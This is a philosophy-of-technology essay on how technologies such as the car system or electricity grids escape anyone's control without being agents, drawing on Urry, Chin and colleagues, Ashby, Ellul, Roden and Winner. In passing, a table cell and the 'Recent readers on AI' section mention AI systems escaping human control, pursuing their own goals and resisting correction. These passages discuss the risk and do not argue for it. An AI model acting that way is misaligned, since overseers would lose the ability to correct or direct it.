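# Technology beyond anyone's control that is not itself an agent

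## What it means to lose control of a technology that has no purposes

Some philosophers and social scientists hold that technology can develop beyond the control of any person, firm or state, even though it has no mind or purposes. On this view, people design, buy and repair every part of it, but nobody controls the whole. Technology out of control has been a theme for at least several centuries, according to the essay *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem*. This concern differs from the fear that a machine will turn against its makers, because it doesn't require a machine with aims. The private car is a good first example because few people think cars have aims.

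The sociologist John Urry (2004), in *The ‘System’ of Automobility*, described the car as part of an "autopoietic", or self-producing, system. He argued that the system became path-dependent (its earlier steps narrowed the later ones) and then expanded across the world. In an earlier paper, *Inhabiting the Car*, Urry (2002) counted petrol refining, road-building, motels, repair workshops, suburban house-building, advertising and urban planning among the system's parts.

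The earlier paper also shows how the parts of the car system reinforce one another. Cars make low-density suburbs possible, and people who live there then need cars to reach work and shops. Local shops lose the customers who used to walk to them, town centres and footpaths decay, and walking gets worse for those who still do it. Bus journeys, with their waits and changes, come to seem clumsy only because cars have made door-to-door travel normal. It therefore makes sense for the next household to buy a car. Urry called the car "immensely flexible and wholly coercive" because it lets people travel when they like but also obliges them to travel. By his figures, about a quarter of the land in London and nearly half of that in Los Angeles is used only for cars. A household that sells its car in protest strands itself without changing the system.

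The suburb and the bus fit Dennis and Urry's description, in a passage that the P2P Foundation's *Systemic Complexity Thinking* reproduces, of how the parts of a complex system can develop collective patterns that none of the parts contains. But some firms chose a good deal of the car system in its early decades. Marletto (2011), in *Structure, agency and change in the car regime*, concluded from a review of the literature that purposeful private actors established the car, using the internal combustion engine to influence markets, then institutions, then society at large. The claim that no one can now reverse the system alone still stands, and Marletto's review supports it by attributing the failure of past attempts at sustainable transport to several kinds of path dependence that reinforce each other. Wells (2023), in *System Confluence and the Reinvention of Automobility*, likewise finds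 powerful lock-ins in an arrangement that emerged in the early 1900s and stabilised after 1945. He adds that decades of changes to cars, roads and drink-driving law still leave more than a million road deaths a year.

### What control requires

To say that the car system is out of control, one needs an account of control that does not assume an engineer operating it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does, and a lottery winner did not control the draw, because luck is not reliable. The paper calls whoever sets the goal an "entity", which may be a person, a company or a loose community such as mathematicians, and calls the means the entity needs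 to reach the goal a "system".

They list four requirements:

- The entity can set goals, and can drop or replace them when they fail.
- Its system has a working control loop, which senses the surroundings, decides what to do, intervenes, and then senses again.
- The system has requisite variety, meaning enough capacity to deal with whatever the surroundings throw at it.
- The goals of any subsystems align sufficiently with the goals of the whole.

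A city council that wants to halve car journeys can fail without facing an opponent. Each election may overturn the goal. The council may count traffic only once every five years and so act on stale figures, or it may have no policy strong enough to get people who live an hour from work out of their cars. Its own housing department may also keep approving estates that buses can't serve.

On this account, control always belongs to someone and applies at a particular level. A delivery company controls whether parcels arrive on time without controlling how each driver takes a corner. A shepherd with a dog controls a flock without controlling every sheep. The car system is the reverse of the flock, because someone controls nearly every vehicle but no one controls the traffic as a whole.

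Chin and colleagues also write control as a function f(g, s), which gives "yes" if a system s can reliably bring about a goal g. An entity controls a goal if it has such a system available. It can control one goal but not another, even when the second is a sub-goal of the first. This helps answer the objection that people cannot lose control of something they never controlled. A parent in a suburb built for cars can reliably get a child to school by nine but may have no reliable way to let the child walk there safely. If children in that town used to walk, the parent has lost control of that goal, even if no one ever controlled the car system.

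People can lose control in this sense without anything else gaining it. Chin and colleagues make this point about AI, and one of their examples is a court swamped with AI-generated fake evidence. The court becomes less able to reach sound verdicts, although no machine has gained power over it.

Some theorists would reject the vocabulary of control altogether. Watson and Brezovec, whom Chin and colleagues discuss, hold that outsiders can only perturb a social system and never command it, so control over politics was never possible. Chin and colleagues answer that the alternatives these critics recommend, such as observing how a system works and shaping its conditions, come close to what they mean by control. This answer seems right as far as it goes, because a definition that made control impossible everywhere could not distinguish a well-run water supply from a failing one.

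### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The third requirement comes from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby and can be stated exactly. Suppose that eight different disturbances can strike a system and that its regulator has two possible responses. These form a grid with a row for each disturbance, a column for each response, and the resulting outcome in each box. The regulator detects the disturbance, which determines the row, and selects a column by responding. Assume that each response gives a different outcome for every disturbance, so no outcome appears twice in the same column.

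The regulator has only two responses for the eight rows, so it must use one of them in at least four rows. Those four boxes are in the same column, so their outcomes all differ. The regulator therefore cannot reduce the number of possible outcomes below four. It would need eight responses to hold the system to a single outcome.

The general statement, as *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives it, is

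V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

where V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) that of the regulator's responses, V(E) the variety left over in the quantities that matter, and K whatever passive buffering absorbs. The subtraction works only if one measures variety in logarithms. Eight disturbances make 3 bits and two responses make 1 bit, so with no buffering 2 bits remain, which is four outcomes. (Subtracting the plain counts would give six, which is wrong.) If thick walls, say, absorbed one more bit, the minimum would fall to two outcomes.

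The notebook page *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* describes the law as a very simple theorem of information theory with profound consequences. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, called it a limited tautology and warned that designers who treat it as an empirical truth may overlook good options. The two judgements are compatible. The conclusion follows by counting if the assumption about the columns holds, but often it does not. For example, a roof keeps out rain, hail and snow with the same response.

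Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do, and only what it will do counts as a response to a disturbance. A council that has the legal power to close a road but never intends to use it has one fewer response than its statutes allow. It is hard to see how anyone could count the rows of the grid for something as large as a city's traffic, so in that case the law is mainly a reason to expect that a few crude controls will leave a lot unregulated.

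### Agents, purposes and tendencies

Calling the car system purposeless requires a standard for what counts as having a purpose. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) sets three conditions that a system must meet to be an agent.

The first condition is individuality: the system must distinguish itself from its surroundings. A living cell does this by maintaining its own boundary, whereas a desk, a pen and a lamp make up a "workplace" only because an observer groups them. The second condition is that the system must be a source of its own activity, though it need not supply the energy. The wind carries a gliding bird, but the bird steers with small movements of its wings. The authors use this example to show that a simple energy account of action is inadequate. The third condition is that the system must regulate what it does by some norm. The authors think that even very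 simple precursors of living cells can meet all three conditions, and they do not restrict agency to living things.

The car system fits this account of agency badly. The sociologist decides whether a motel belongs to it, and drivers, firms and planners do the acting. If car traffic falls in some city, nothing detects that the whole system has shrunk and tries to restore it. A carmaker may respond, but only to protect its own sales. Urry calls the car system "autopoietic", which does bring it closer to an agent than his critics might like, because Barandiaran and colleagues also treat self-maintenance as part of agency. But they require adaptive regulation as well, and suburbs can lead to more cars, and cars to more suburbs, without any.

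A heated room illustrates the difference between a tendency, a function and a purpose. When the heating is off in winter, the room has a tendency to drift towards the outdoor temperature, but it isn't trying to get cold and can't fail at it. A thermostat set to 20°C has the function of holding the room at that temperature. It can do this job badly, and the goal belongs to whoever set the dial. The person who wants to be warm has a purpose, which is a state she acts to bring about and can revise. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) distinguishes purpose from tendency by writing that in agents, goals take the place of equilibria.

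A steady direction of change is not evidence of purpose. A room cools steadily without any purpose, and a city may spread along its roads for decades in the same way, even though its inhabitants have many purposes. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) point out in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that one can describe even a broken thermostat, stuck at 20°C, as having the goal of 20°C, or a rock as having the goal of rolling downhill. They conclude that any judgment about agency depends on prior choices about boundaries, causes and what counts as a meaningful goal. Formal tests for goals are contentious for the same reason.

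Control and agency are thus separate questions, and a thing can fall on either side of each.

| | Someone controls it | No one controls it |
|---|---|---|
| **It is an agent** | A lorry driver, as regards the deliveries the company assigns | An AI system in a takeover scenario, pursuing goals of its own |
| **It is not an agent** | A room that a working thermostat keeps at 20°C | The car system |

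Chin and colleagues observe that most writing on AI and loss of control concerns takeover by capable systems with the wrong goals. The car system shows that people can also lose control of a technology that has no goals of its own.

### Three views of technology

In the philosophy of technology, instrumentalism is the view that technologies are neutral means, so one can judge only the ends they serve. A car can take a surgeon to the hospital or a burglar to a house, and it deserves neither praise nor blame for either trip. Substantivism is the opposing view that technology has a character of its own, which displaces other values whatever its users intend. Urry's remark about public transport gives a small example, since people who meant only to get to work ended up judging every bus by the standards of the car. The French thinker Jacques Ellul, who wrote that technique augments itself, gave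 substantivism one of its best-known forms.

Technological determinism is the causal claim that technology develops by its own logic and that this development shapes society. One can accept the substantivist's point about values and still deny that events had to go this way. Urry seems to have done so. According to a Times Higher Education review of his later book with Dennis, the pair reject determinism and sketch three quite different futures for the coming decades, from local sustainability to regional warlordism.

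### Operation and development

"Out of control" can describe a machine or a history. A driver whose brakes fail has lost control of a car's operation. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* summarizes the mathematician Norbert Wiener's work on how designers can also lose control of their machines. If a game has known legal moves and a clear way to score them, a program that can adjust its play to raise its score can learn to beat the person who wrote it. Wiener compared such cases to Goethe's sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to do his work and cannot make it stop. The usual remedy is more engineering, to specify the instructions better, predict what could go wrong and limit the damage.

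Development consists of which technologies spread, how they change, and what a society rearranges to suit them. Here the essay draws on the political theorist Langdon Winner. Who designs a technology, and why, probably matters a good deal while the conventions around it are still unsettled. Once the technology matures, its consequences may have only a loose connection with those origins. If that is right, the car's founders can have acted with purpose, as Marletto describes, even though no one steers its development today, because launching the car gives a firm no particular power over how its role has changed during a century of suburban growth.

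It also follows that one cannot infer intentions from effects. The essay's example is Robert Caro's story that the New York planner Robert Moses ordered low bridges on the roads to Long Island to keep buses, and the poor people who rode them, away from the beaches. According to the essay, the story has not held up, though Moses's prejudices are not in doubt.

People can get better at controlling how a technology operates without gaining any control over how it develops. A fleet of driverless cars that never crashed would be well controlled in Wiener's sense, but its passengers could still live thirty miles from work with no other way of getting there.

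## Ellul and Roden on technique that augments itself

Jacques Ellul, a sociologist in the law faculty at Bordeaux, tried to explain why people lose control of how technology develops even while they get better at operating it. In *The Technological Society*, Ellul (1954) called his subject technique, by which he meant every method, in any field, that people have arrived at by reasoning and that is the most efficient available at the time. Technique in this sense includes railway timetables, police filing systems and propaganda campaigns as well as machinery. Elwell (2026), in *Technique and Control*, divides technique into physical technology, organisation and a goal-directed way of thinking. He connects it with what the sociologist Max Weber called rationalisation, in which people come to act less from custom, values and feeling and more from calculation of means to ends.

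People have always had techniques, since even a regular way of striking a flint to get a spark is one. But Ellul argued that before the eighteenth century techniques were few, local and slow to change, so people could fit them to their existing way of life. Swiss soldiers of the sixteenth century carried at least nine forms of the great sword, because smiths followed their own habits and tastes and nobody was looking for the one best sword. In his view, the relation between technique and society changed afterwards. He compared this to fifty identical shells, of which forty-nine explode in a remote place and one explodes in the middle of a platoon, with very different results.

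### The characteristics of modern technique

Ellul identified five main characteristics of modern technique: automatism, self-augmentation, monism, universalism and autonomy. Automatism means that measurement settles the choice of method. He held that once engineers have found one method more efficient than another, they no more choose between them than they choose whether four is greater than three. Methods that nobody has rationalised lose out in the same way. For example, a government that faces hostile propaganda can answer it only with propaganda of its own, not with culture or religion.

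Ellul knew of apparent exceptions. Some firms bought patents to shelve them, or bought working machinery and destroyed it, as happened with England's largest glass factory in 1933. Ellul took such cases to show that capitalism obstructs technique and that technique would eventually crush it. Seventy years after that forecast, capitalism still exists. The cases are more naturally read as evidence that owners can refuse an efficient method when it doesn't pay.

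Self-augmentation is growth that no one directs. Thousands of people make small improvements, some through the factory suggestion box, until it hardly matters who takes the next large step. Ellul noted that by 1939 researchers in Germany, Norway, the Soviet Union, the United States and France had reached almost the same point in atomic research. Each new technique also makes others possible, as the internal-combustion engine did for the car and the submarine. Planners devised operational research for military decisions, but it turned out to apply to decisions of every kind.

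Ellul's monism was the view that techniques form a single whole, from which people cannot keep the good parts and discard the bad. He used it to answer instrumentalism. He argued that a driver who kills a neighbour with a car is committing a crime, not using the car, because a technique includes the correct way of using it. He thought that bad consequences follow from correct use. For example, the police have to watch everyone to be sure of catching criminals, whichever party governs.

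Ellul also claimed that atomic research had to pass through the bomb, because engineers must solve all the problems of a bomb before they can build an atomic power station. The history doesn't support this, since Enrico Fermi's team ran a reactor in Chicago in December 1942, more than two years before the first bomb test. Ellul's claim that states paid for the research because of the war is better supported, but it implies that the order of events depended on who was paying.

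Universalism has a geographical side and a qualitative one. When France built an oil port at Lavéra, the international tanker trade determined the depth of the channel, the docks and the storage tanks. Without such a port, small boats had to carry the oil ashore, which added about three dollars a ton to the cost. Techniques also spread into every kind of activity and replace other ties between people. Ellul observed that a surgical team that knows an operation can perform it without speaking.

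For Ellul, technique is autonomous when people judge it only by technical standards, so politics, economics and morals no longer direct it. His first example is Frederick Winslow Taylor, the American pioneer of factory management, who treated the industrial plant as a closed organism and designed it without asking what it was for. Another example comes from the historian Sigfried Giedion's study of bread. Large machines saved bakeries no time because living dough needed so many pauses and precautions. Manufacturers therefore altered the bread to suit the machines, and their success depended on a change in what people liked to eat. Ellul allowed that technique is still subject to physical and biological laws.

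Ellul wrote that technique "pursues no end, professed or unprofessed". It develops in a purely causal way, as earlier techniques supply the elements of later ones. Kevin Kelly, by contrast, later attributed wants to technology as a whole. In Ellul's account, people apply the standard of efficiency in one local decision after another, but nothing works to bring about an efficient world, so what he described is a tendency in the sense of the heated room example.

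### The two laws and the missing feedback

One of Ellul's two laws of self-augmentation is that technical progress is irreversible within a given civilisation. He argued that every invention leads to others, and that people have no more reason to stop inventing than to stop counting, since they can always add one. He applied this only to techniques as a whole, because a particular technique can stall or disappear, and he allowed for losses when an entire society collapses. These exemptions make the law hard to refute. For example, a country that bans a pesticide has not reversed progress under the law if its farmers switch to another one. Testing the law would require a measure of all techniques together, and Ellul doubted that anyone could accurately describe even their total effects.

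The other law is that technical progress tends to be geometric rather than arithmetic. If a society starts with ten techniques, geometric growth that doubles the number each decade gives it 20, 40 and then 80, while arithmetic growth that adds ten each decade gives it 20, 30 and then 40. Ellul argued that progress is geometric because a discovery brings advances in several branches at once and because techniques combine with one another.

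There are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs of n techniques, so ten techniques give 45 pairs and twenty give 190. This is a reason to expect acceleration, but it doesn't establish a geometric rate, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of n, most pairs are useless, and someone has to spend time and money trying them. Ellul added that the number of scientists and technicians had doubled every decade for a century and a half. Fifteen doublings multiply a number by 32,768, and no profession can keep growing like that within a population that grows more slowly.

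His account of how techniques create problems for other techniques is more convincing. To make housework easier, people installed units that flushed kitchen waste down the sink. The waste polluted the rivers, so towns that drew drinking water from them needed a way to purify it. Bacteria can break down the waste, but they use a great deal of oxygen, so engineers had to work out how to add oxygen to a river. Something similar happened in the eighteenth-century textile trade. The flying shuttle of 1733 created a demand for more yarn, James Hargreaves's spinning jenny then produced more yarn than weavers could use, and Edmund Cartwright built a power loom to use it. In both cases, people responded sensibly to each problem, but nobody planned the whole sequence.

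By the 1970s Ellul thought the term "technological society" no longer went far enough. In *The Technological System* (1980, first published in French in 1977), he described technology as a system and as the environment in which people now live. He claimed that this system lacks feedback to correct its errors. In Chin and colleagues' terms, the system as a whole has no working control loop.

The earlier book already contained cases of this kind. Planters in Brazil cleared forests to grow sugar cane, which looked productive, but then the rivers became torrents, erosion carried away the topsoil, and whole regions lost the capacity to produce food. Experts announced that the insecticide DDT was harmless to warm-blooded animals, and people used it widely. In 1951 researchers noticed that it poisoned such animals when dissolved in fat, and calves that drank contaminated milk developed rickets.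 Ellul thought that people can never foresee all the effects of a technique, and that they abandon a harmful one only when another technical advance allows them to. These cases support the claim that correction comes late, but they don't show that it never comes. Scientists did detect the harm from DDT, and several medical congresses publicised it, though it remained uncertain whether anyone with the power to act would do so.

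In a foreword to the 1964 American edition, Ellul answered readers who accused him of fatalism. He said he had described a probable course of events, as a doctor describes the likely course of a disease. A general war, God's intervention, or enough people deciding to assert their freedom could prove him wrong. This is in tension with the main text, where he writes of technique that "no power on earth can withstand its pressures". The conditional forecast is easier to defend. But in the same foreword he held that individual acts do not at present influence social mechanisms, so it is unclear how the resistance he hoped for could begin.

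### Heidegger's contrast

The German philosopher Martin Heidegger is the other thinker most often called a substantivist. For him, modern technology is above all a way in which the world appears to people, so that a river, for instance, appears as a supply of power. David Roden, a philosopher at the Open University, writes in *In and Out of Control* that Heidegger thought technology displaces other ways of relating to Being, whereas Ellul gave a naturalistic account of the conditions under which technique displaces other values. Heystee (2023), in *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique*, adds that Heidegger saw modern technique as the outcome of a destiny thousands of years old. Ellul attributed it to five circumstances that happened to coincide in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries: long technical experience, a growing population, a suitable economy, a society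 loose enough to change, and a clear intention to pursue technique. Historians can therefore check much of what Ellul says, as the Chicago reactor case shows, but it is much less clear what evidence could count against Heidegger.

### Roden's objection to efficiency

Roden tries to keep Ellul's account of runaway growth without his claim about values. *In and Out of Control* separates Ellul's theory that the essence of technique is efficiency from his theory of the conditions under which technique becomes autonomous. Roden criticises the idea that technique has this essence and reformulates the account of autonomy without it. This matters because readers still put efficiency at the centre of Ellul's thought. Nikoletos (2024), for example, who compares Ellul with the philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis, takes efficiency to be Ellul's defining characteristic of modern technology.

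Efficiency is a ratio of output to input, and someone has to decide what counts as each. Suppose a bakery can make 1,000 loaves either with machines, using 10 hours of labour and 500 kilowatt-hours of electricity, or by hand, using 40 hours and 200 kilowatt-hours. All the handmade loaves are still good to eat after four days, but only 200 of the machine-made ones are. Which method is more efficient then depends on which of three reasonable measures is used. Machines make more loaves per hour of labour, but baking by hand makes more loaves per kilowatt-hour, and more loaves per hour of labour if only those still good after four days are counted.

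| Measure of efficiency | With machines | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Loaves per hour of labour | 100 | 25 |
| Loaves per kilowatt-hour | 2 | 5 |
| Loaves good after four days, per hour of labour | 20 | 25 |

The baker could combine labour and electricity into a single cost, but she would need their prices. If an hour of labour costs €20, the machines are cheaper as long as electricity costs less than €2 per kilowatt-hour. The technique of baking doesn't determine either price, or whether she should care how long the bread keeps.

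Ellul's comparison with three and four therefore works only when one method does at least as well as the other in every respect and better in some. It fails for a case in his own book, in which firms gave up a highly productive system to get steadier output. Ellul says they had merely found that system less efficient from another point of view. But if efficiency depends on the point of view, someone has to choose which point of view to use.

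Ellul could reply that technique changes what people value, as when customers learned to like factory bread. That does happen, so we should not treat tastes as fixed. But Ellul would still have to explain who changed people's tastes and why the effort succeeded. Efficiency cannot explain this, because factory bread became the efficient choice only after customers had accepted it.

### Repeatable techniques

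Roden's other argument starts from Ellul's own account of how technique grows. Techniques can augment one another only if people can repeat them outside the setting in which they arose. Roden explains this with the French philosopher Jacques Derrida's idea of iterability, a sign's capacity to work again in new contexts. A word has meaning only because many people can use it on many occasions. *Disconnection at the Limit* (Roden, 2018) summarises Derrida's view that this repetition works only if people can also misuse the word, so no fixed set of rules can define it.

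The same goes for a technique such as sorting punched cards. In Ellul's examples, offices used the cards to analyse their inventories, and the French police used them to search for crimes by the hour, the weapon or the goods stolen. A manager judges the result by money saved and a detective by cases solved, and the sorting method does not determine which standard to use. If the method could serve only one purpose, it could not have spread from offices to the police. Techniques can multiply because they are not tied to one purpose, and this is also a reason to doubt that they carry one set of values with them.

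Ellul has a partial answer. The manager and the detective both want the cards sorted quickly, so perhaps efficiency survives as a thin value, that of getting more of whatever people want with less. Even this thin value excludes something, since a craftsman's enjoyment of a slow method for its own sake doesn't count towards it. But it is compatible with very different societies, and Ellul claimed far more when he wrote that technique creates a new morality and takes over the whole of civilisation.

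Roden concludes that technical processes may be self-augmenting and uncontrollable, much as Ellul described, but that there are no grounds for claiming that they prescribe a particular set of values. He later denied that technology across the planet is even "an autonomous monster ruled by impersonal principles of efficiency", and he describes its growth as contrary to any end. This position is more modest than Ellul's and more plausible, because a technology can upset many values without favouring a particular replacement.

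If a technique is repeatable, its inventor cannot settle in advance what other people will do with it. But a government may still license, tax or ban it, so repeatability alone doesn't show that nobody can control the technique. One would also need a reason why such measures fail.

### The wide human and disconnection

Roden also describes how a technology could become an agent in its own right, which differs from self-augmentation. He first distinguishes two senses of "human". Members of the species *Homo sapiens* are human in the narrow sense. In *The Disconnection Thesis*, Roden (2013) uses "wide human" for the planet-wide network of people and their technical artefacts, and for anything that both depends on that network to function and contributes to it. Mobile phones, toothbrushes and farm animals are therefore wide humans.

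People and the network depend on each other. A city cannot operate without people, and people cannot do arithmetic with large numbers unless their culture has taught them numerals and routines such as long division. The network has even altered human bodies. Dairy herding favoured genes for digesting milk in adulthood.

A "wide descendant" of humanity is something that comes out of this network through a technical process, such as a child with altered genes, a synthetic organism or an AI system. It becomes posthuman, in Roden's sense, when it disconnects, meaning that it originated in the wide human network but now acts outside it. It could then acquire purposes that no human had set. Roden restricts disconnection to agents, because otherwise every shipwreck and discarded phone would count as posthuman once people stopped using it. He introduced this concept of an agent in *Posthuman Life*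 (2014). Such an agent need not be a person or use language, but it must maintain itself and be able to exploit the world to survive.

Delivery robots can illustrate the difference. If the firm that owns them collapses and the robots go on finding electricity, repairing one another and deciding where to go, they have disconnected. If instead the firm thrives, its rivals buy robots too, cities rebuild their pavements to suit them and local shops close, this is self-augmentation. Possibly nobody can stop it, but each robot still runs errands for an owner and would stop without one. People have become more dependent on the network, and the robots have not left it. The network as a whole cannot disconnect from humanity, since people are among its parts.

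The distinction is clear enough for robots, but Roden doubts that it works as a general test. He imagines a "hyperplastic" agent that can make arbitrarily fine changes to its own structure. Such an agent might have no use for ideas like belief and desire, and people might be unable to recognise it as an agent. Roden therefore accepts that his theory has no criteria for telling when a disconnection has occurred.

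### Whether Ellul treats an abstraction as a thing

Ellul's wording invites the charge of reification, the mistake of treating an abstraction as a thing. He wrote that technique had become "a reality in itself", with its own laws and a life independent of human decisions. Yet technique exists only where particular people and machines carry out operations, such as sorting cards or baking bread. Heystee concedes that Ellul often seems to ascribe agency to technique, but denies that he meant this literally. Heystee's remedy is to rewrite Ellul's sentences, where possible, to describe people performing technical operations.

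Nordenhoug (2024), in *Technological Agency*, thinks that this kind of translation misses Ellul's point. People are used to speaking of "our" institutions and "our" progress. Ellul wrote "it" to challenge that "we", so a reader who turns every "it" back into "we" has assumed that Ellul was wrong.

In the 1964 foreword, Ellul defended his account by arguing that a collective social reality exists which is more than the sum of individual actions. He was describing large groups and broad trends, and he did not deny that individuals have some freedom. Language is a good parallel, since it exists only in its speakers, yet none of them can change its grammar by deciding to. Ellul also compared the information circuits of a modern factory to a brain, but warned that this was only a simile and that the structure was not alive in any way.

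One can test the charge by rewriting Ellul's sentences with people as their subjects and asking whether they still explain as much. The story of the kitchen waste does, because every step in it was already something that householders or engineers did. But the claim that technique tolerates no moral judgment becomes the claim that engineers, managers and officials never let a moral objection affect their choice of method, which is surely too strong. Ellul himself mentions a union leader who was fiercely condemned for calling productivity in times of recession a "social scourge". This is good evidence of social pressure, but it is also evidence that people do raise such objections. Heystee admits that the autonomy of technique is the hardest part to rewrite in this way, which suggests that this part of the theory depends most on the abstraction.

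Roden is better placed to answer the charge. He treats the wide human as an "assemblage", a term he takes from the philosopher Manuel DeLanda. An assemblage has powers that none of its parts has, but those powers depend on the parts, and any part can in principle exist apart from the whole. So a network can have real effects without being an extra entity behind the people and machines. But Roden acknowledges that his later arguments threaten the concept of the wide human too, because they imply that it is just another reification of "us".

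### Recent readers on AI

Heystee applies Ellul's ideas to fears about AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and organisations such as the Center for AI Safety warn that a future AI system may escape human control and pursue harmful ends. Heystee replies that technology is already out of control, meaning that it works against human interests or purposes and there is no obvious way to make it serve them again. In his view, a society organised for maximum efficiency is not organised for human ends, and AI will develop under the same pressure for efficiency. He argues, for instance, that image-recognition and language-processing software arose because earlier techniques had produced more data than people could handle, not because of curiosity or financial incentives.

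That dismissal of money goes further than Ellul, who wrote that technique has to bring money, prestige or force, and that nobody would fund technical research without such motives. It also faces Roden's objection. If efficiency has no meaning until someone decides what to count, an efficient society may serve somebody's purposes very well, and Heystee would have to show separately that it works against human interests in general. Heystee's argument also gives no reason to worry less about Bostrom's scenario. An AI system that resisted correction would be a different problem from an industry that nobody steers, and people could face both.

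Elwell pays more attention to who benefits. He expects general artificial intelligence, along with quantum computing and 5G networks, to enhance the power and control of organisations. He argues that large bureaucracies developed such techniques to suit themselves and are best placed to exploit them. His chapter *The Technological System* describes Ellul's technique as often functioning independently of human will, and the word "often" allows for cases in which somebody does decide. On Elwell's account, a company that adopts AI may gain control over its staff and customers. But he regards the growth of such organisations as the main trend of social evolution, and he traces it back to the dawn of civilisation, long before today's companies could have chosen it.

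## How people act through networks and infrastructures

Ellul wrote about technique as a whole, but most people deal with technology as customers, engineers or managers of a particular system, such as a telephone network or an electricity grid. Winner (1977), in *Autonomous Technology*, started from Ellul's book and asked what people in these positions can still know, judge and control. He used "autonomous technology" as a label for every view on which technology has somehow escaped human control. He wanted to find out which experiences lay behind these views and whether the views made sense, though he didn't endorse all of them.

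### Mastery and its loss

According to Winner, Western writers have usually pictured people and their tools as master and slave. Aristotle thought that masters would need no slaves if a shuttle could weave by itself. Francis Bacon recommended power over nature as a nobler ambition than power over other people. With this picture go the beliefs that people know best what they have made, that they firmly control it, and that it is neutral, as instrumentalists claim.

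Winner, who described modern technologies as "tools without handles", thought that modern experience had weakened the beliefs that people understand what they make, that they control it and that it is neutral. Specialists understand little outside their own field, and most people are helpless when a complicated machine breaks down. Weapons programmes and motorway networks seem to keep growing under their own momentum. Technologies also favour some ends over others, and Winner doubted that anyone would call industrial technology neutral towards the highest ideals of medieval society.

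The point about knowledge is the weakest of the three, because people can control things they don't understand, as most drivers do with their cars. But ignorance makes people depend on experts, and they then find it harder to judge whether a system is worth having.

### Drift and the technological imperative

"Technological drift" is Winner's term for the build-up of consequences that nobody chose. The Athenian poet Solon already warned that nobody can tell how an action will end once it has begun, and Hannah Arendt argued that every act sets off reactions without any natural stopping point. But Winner noticed that people could have foreseen many side effects of modern technology and hadn't looked for them. City officials could have predicted rising traffic noise and limited it before it damaged anyone's health. Children had watched television for almost thirty years before social scientists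 took its effects on them seriously.

He explained this neglect by saying that unintended consequences are "not not intended". Promoters of a new technology expect it to have more uses than they can list, and they regard a demand to know all the results in advance as an attack on progress. He called the outcome a voluntary determinism. If he is right, drift is partly a policy, because a society could insist on more foresight and accept slower innovation. The examples are therefore better evidence that nobody controlled the technology than that nobody could have.

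Another source of pressure is the technological imperative, the need to supply the conditions a technology requires to work. People who adopted the car, for example, had to supply roads and petrol. Heart transplants created a shortage of donor hearts, which no one had needed before. Winner quoted the historian David Landes on a longer chain of needs, which ran from textile machinery through coal, steam engines and iron to the railways, which then needed more coal and iron. Sometimes people prepare the conditions before the technology arrives, as when a government rebuilds its institutions to make industry possible.

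The imperative is conditional. If you want a certain end and have chosen a certain means to it, you must provide whatever the means requires. In principle, anyone can escape by giving up the end or choosing another means, but escape is hard because people come to depend on the means for the necessities of life. Once a city relies on electricity for cooking, heating and pumping water, a proposal not to build the next power station sounds mad, even though nobody decided that demand should have no limit.

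### Reverse adaptation

People may also change their goals to suit the means they have, which Winner called reverse adaptation. His best example is the American college entrance test. Schools used multiple-choice tests, which a computer could score, to measure what students had learned. Students then spent much of their final year practising for the tests, and writing declined because the tests didn't measure it. According to an official of the testing organisation, teachers warned that schools would not value writing unless the College Board tested it.

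Even a wish as general as talking to distant friends can become a need for a national telephone network. Winner remarked that he voted for the whole network of his electricity company, Consolidated Edison, every time he switched on his typewriter.

Winner went on to propose a much stronger hypothesis, that large systems beyond a certain level of development can no longer let people set their purposes freely. The school example doesn't establish this, because the teachers who complained still valued writing, and the College Board added a compulsory essay to its main test in 2005. It made the essay optional in 2016 and dropped it for most students in 2021.

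### The charge of animism

Winner described systems as demanding and resisting, which invites the complaint that he, like Ellul, treated machines as living things. He responded by asking where their apparent life comes from. In E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops*, people live underground, depend on a machine for everything, and end up worshipping it. Karl Marx described the factory as a mechanical monster with workers as its appendages. Winner read such images as showing that people transfer their own skill and activity into an apparatus and then experience it as something foreign.

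Marx thought that a capitalist stood behind the machinery and profited from it. Winner used the story of Edgar Allan Poe to illustrate how later writers disagreed with Marx. Poe investigated a famous chess-playing automaton and correctly concluded that a man was hiding inside. Winner suggested that Poe would probably find nobody inside today, because in Ellul's view anyone at the controls has to follow the course the system requires.

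He replied to the charge of reification that social scientists also treat "society", "the family" and "bureaucracy" as things, and could hardly do otherwise. That others do the same doesn't make Ellul's claims true. "The family moved to Leeds" is harmless because we can say which members decided to move and which had to come along. We need the same detail about technical systems, and the industrial economist Seymour Melman feared that talk of runaway technology would discourage people from looking for it. Writing about American weapons programmes, he insisted that men may be captives "but only of other men". Winner granted that such criticisms make a great deal of sense and that his own approach leaves out much of politics.

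### Hughes on the growth of electricity supply

The historian Thomas Hughes compares electrification in Chicago, Berlin and London between 1880 and 1930 in *Networks of Power* (1983). He counts power companies, banks and regulations as parts of an electrical system, along with generators and wires.

Hughes borrowed the term "reverse salient" from military history, where it means a section of an advancing front that has fallen behind the rest. Thomas Edison's low-voltage direct current needed too much expensive copper to travel far, so every district needed its own power station. This held back the whole system and attracted inventors, who solved the problem with transformers and alternating current. Growth can therefore have a clear direction without an overall plan, because engineers keep working on whichever part is lagging.

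His account of the load factor explains why managers kept looking for new uses for electricity. The load factor is the average load divided by the peak load. A company must build enough plant to meet the peak, and it pays for that plant even when most of it stands idle.

Suppose the peak load is 100 MW and the plant costs $10 million a year in interest and depreciation. At an average load of 40 MW, the company sells 40 × 8,760 = 350,400 megawatt-hours a year, so the capital cost is about $28.50 per megawatt-hour. At an average of 60 MW, it sells 525,600 megawatt-hours, and the capital cost of each falls by a third, to about $19. Fuel costs don't fall this way, and the saving disappears if the new customers raise the peak. A manager whose customers mostly use power for evening lighting therefore wants customers who use it at other times. Factories that drew 30 MW for sixteen off-peak hours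 a day would raise the average from 40 MW to 60 MW.

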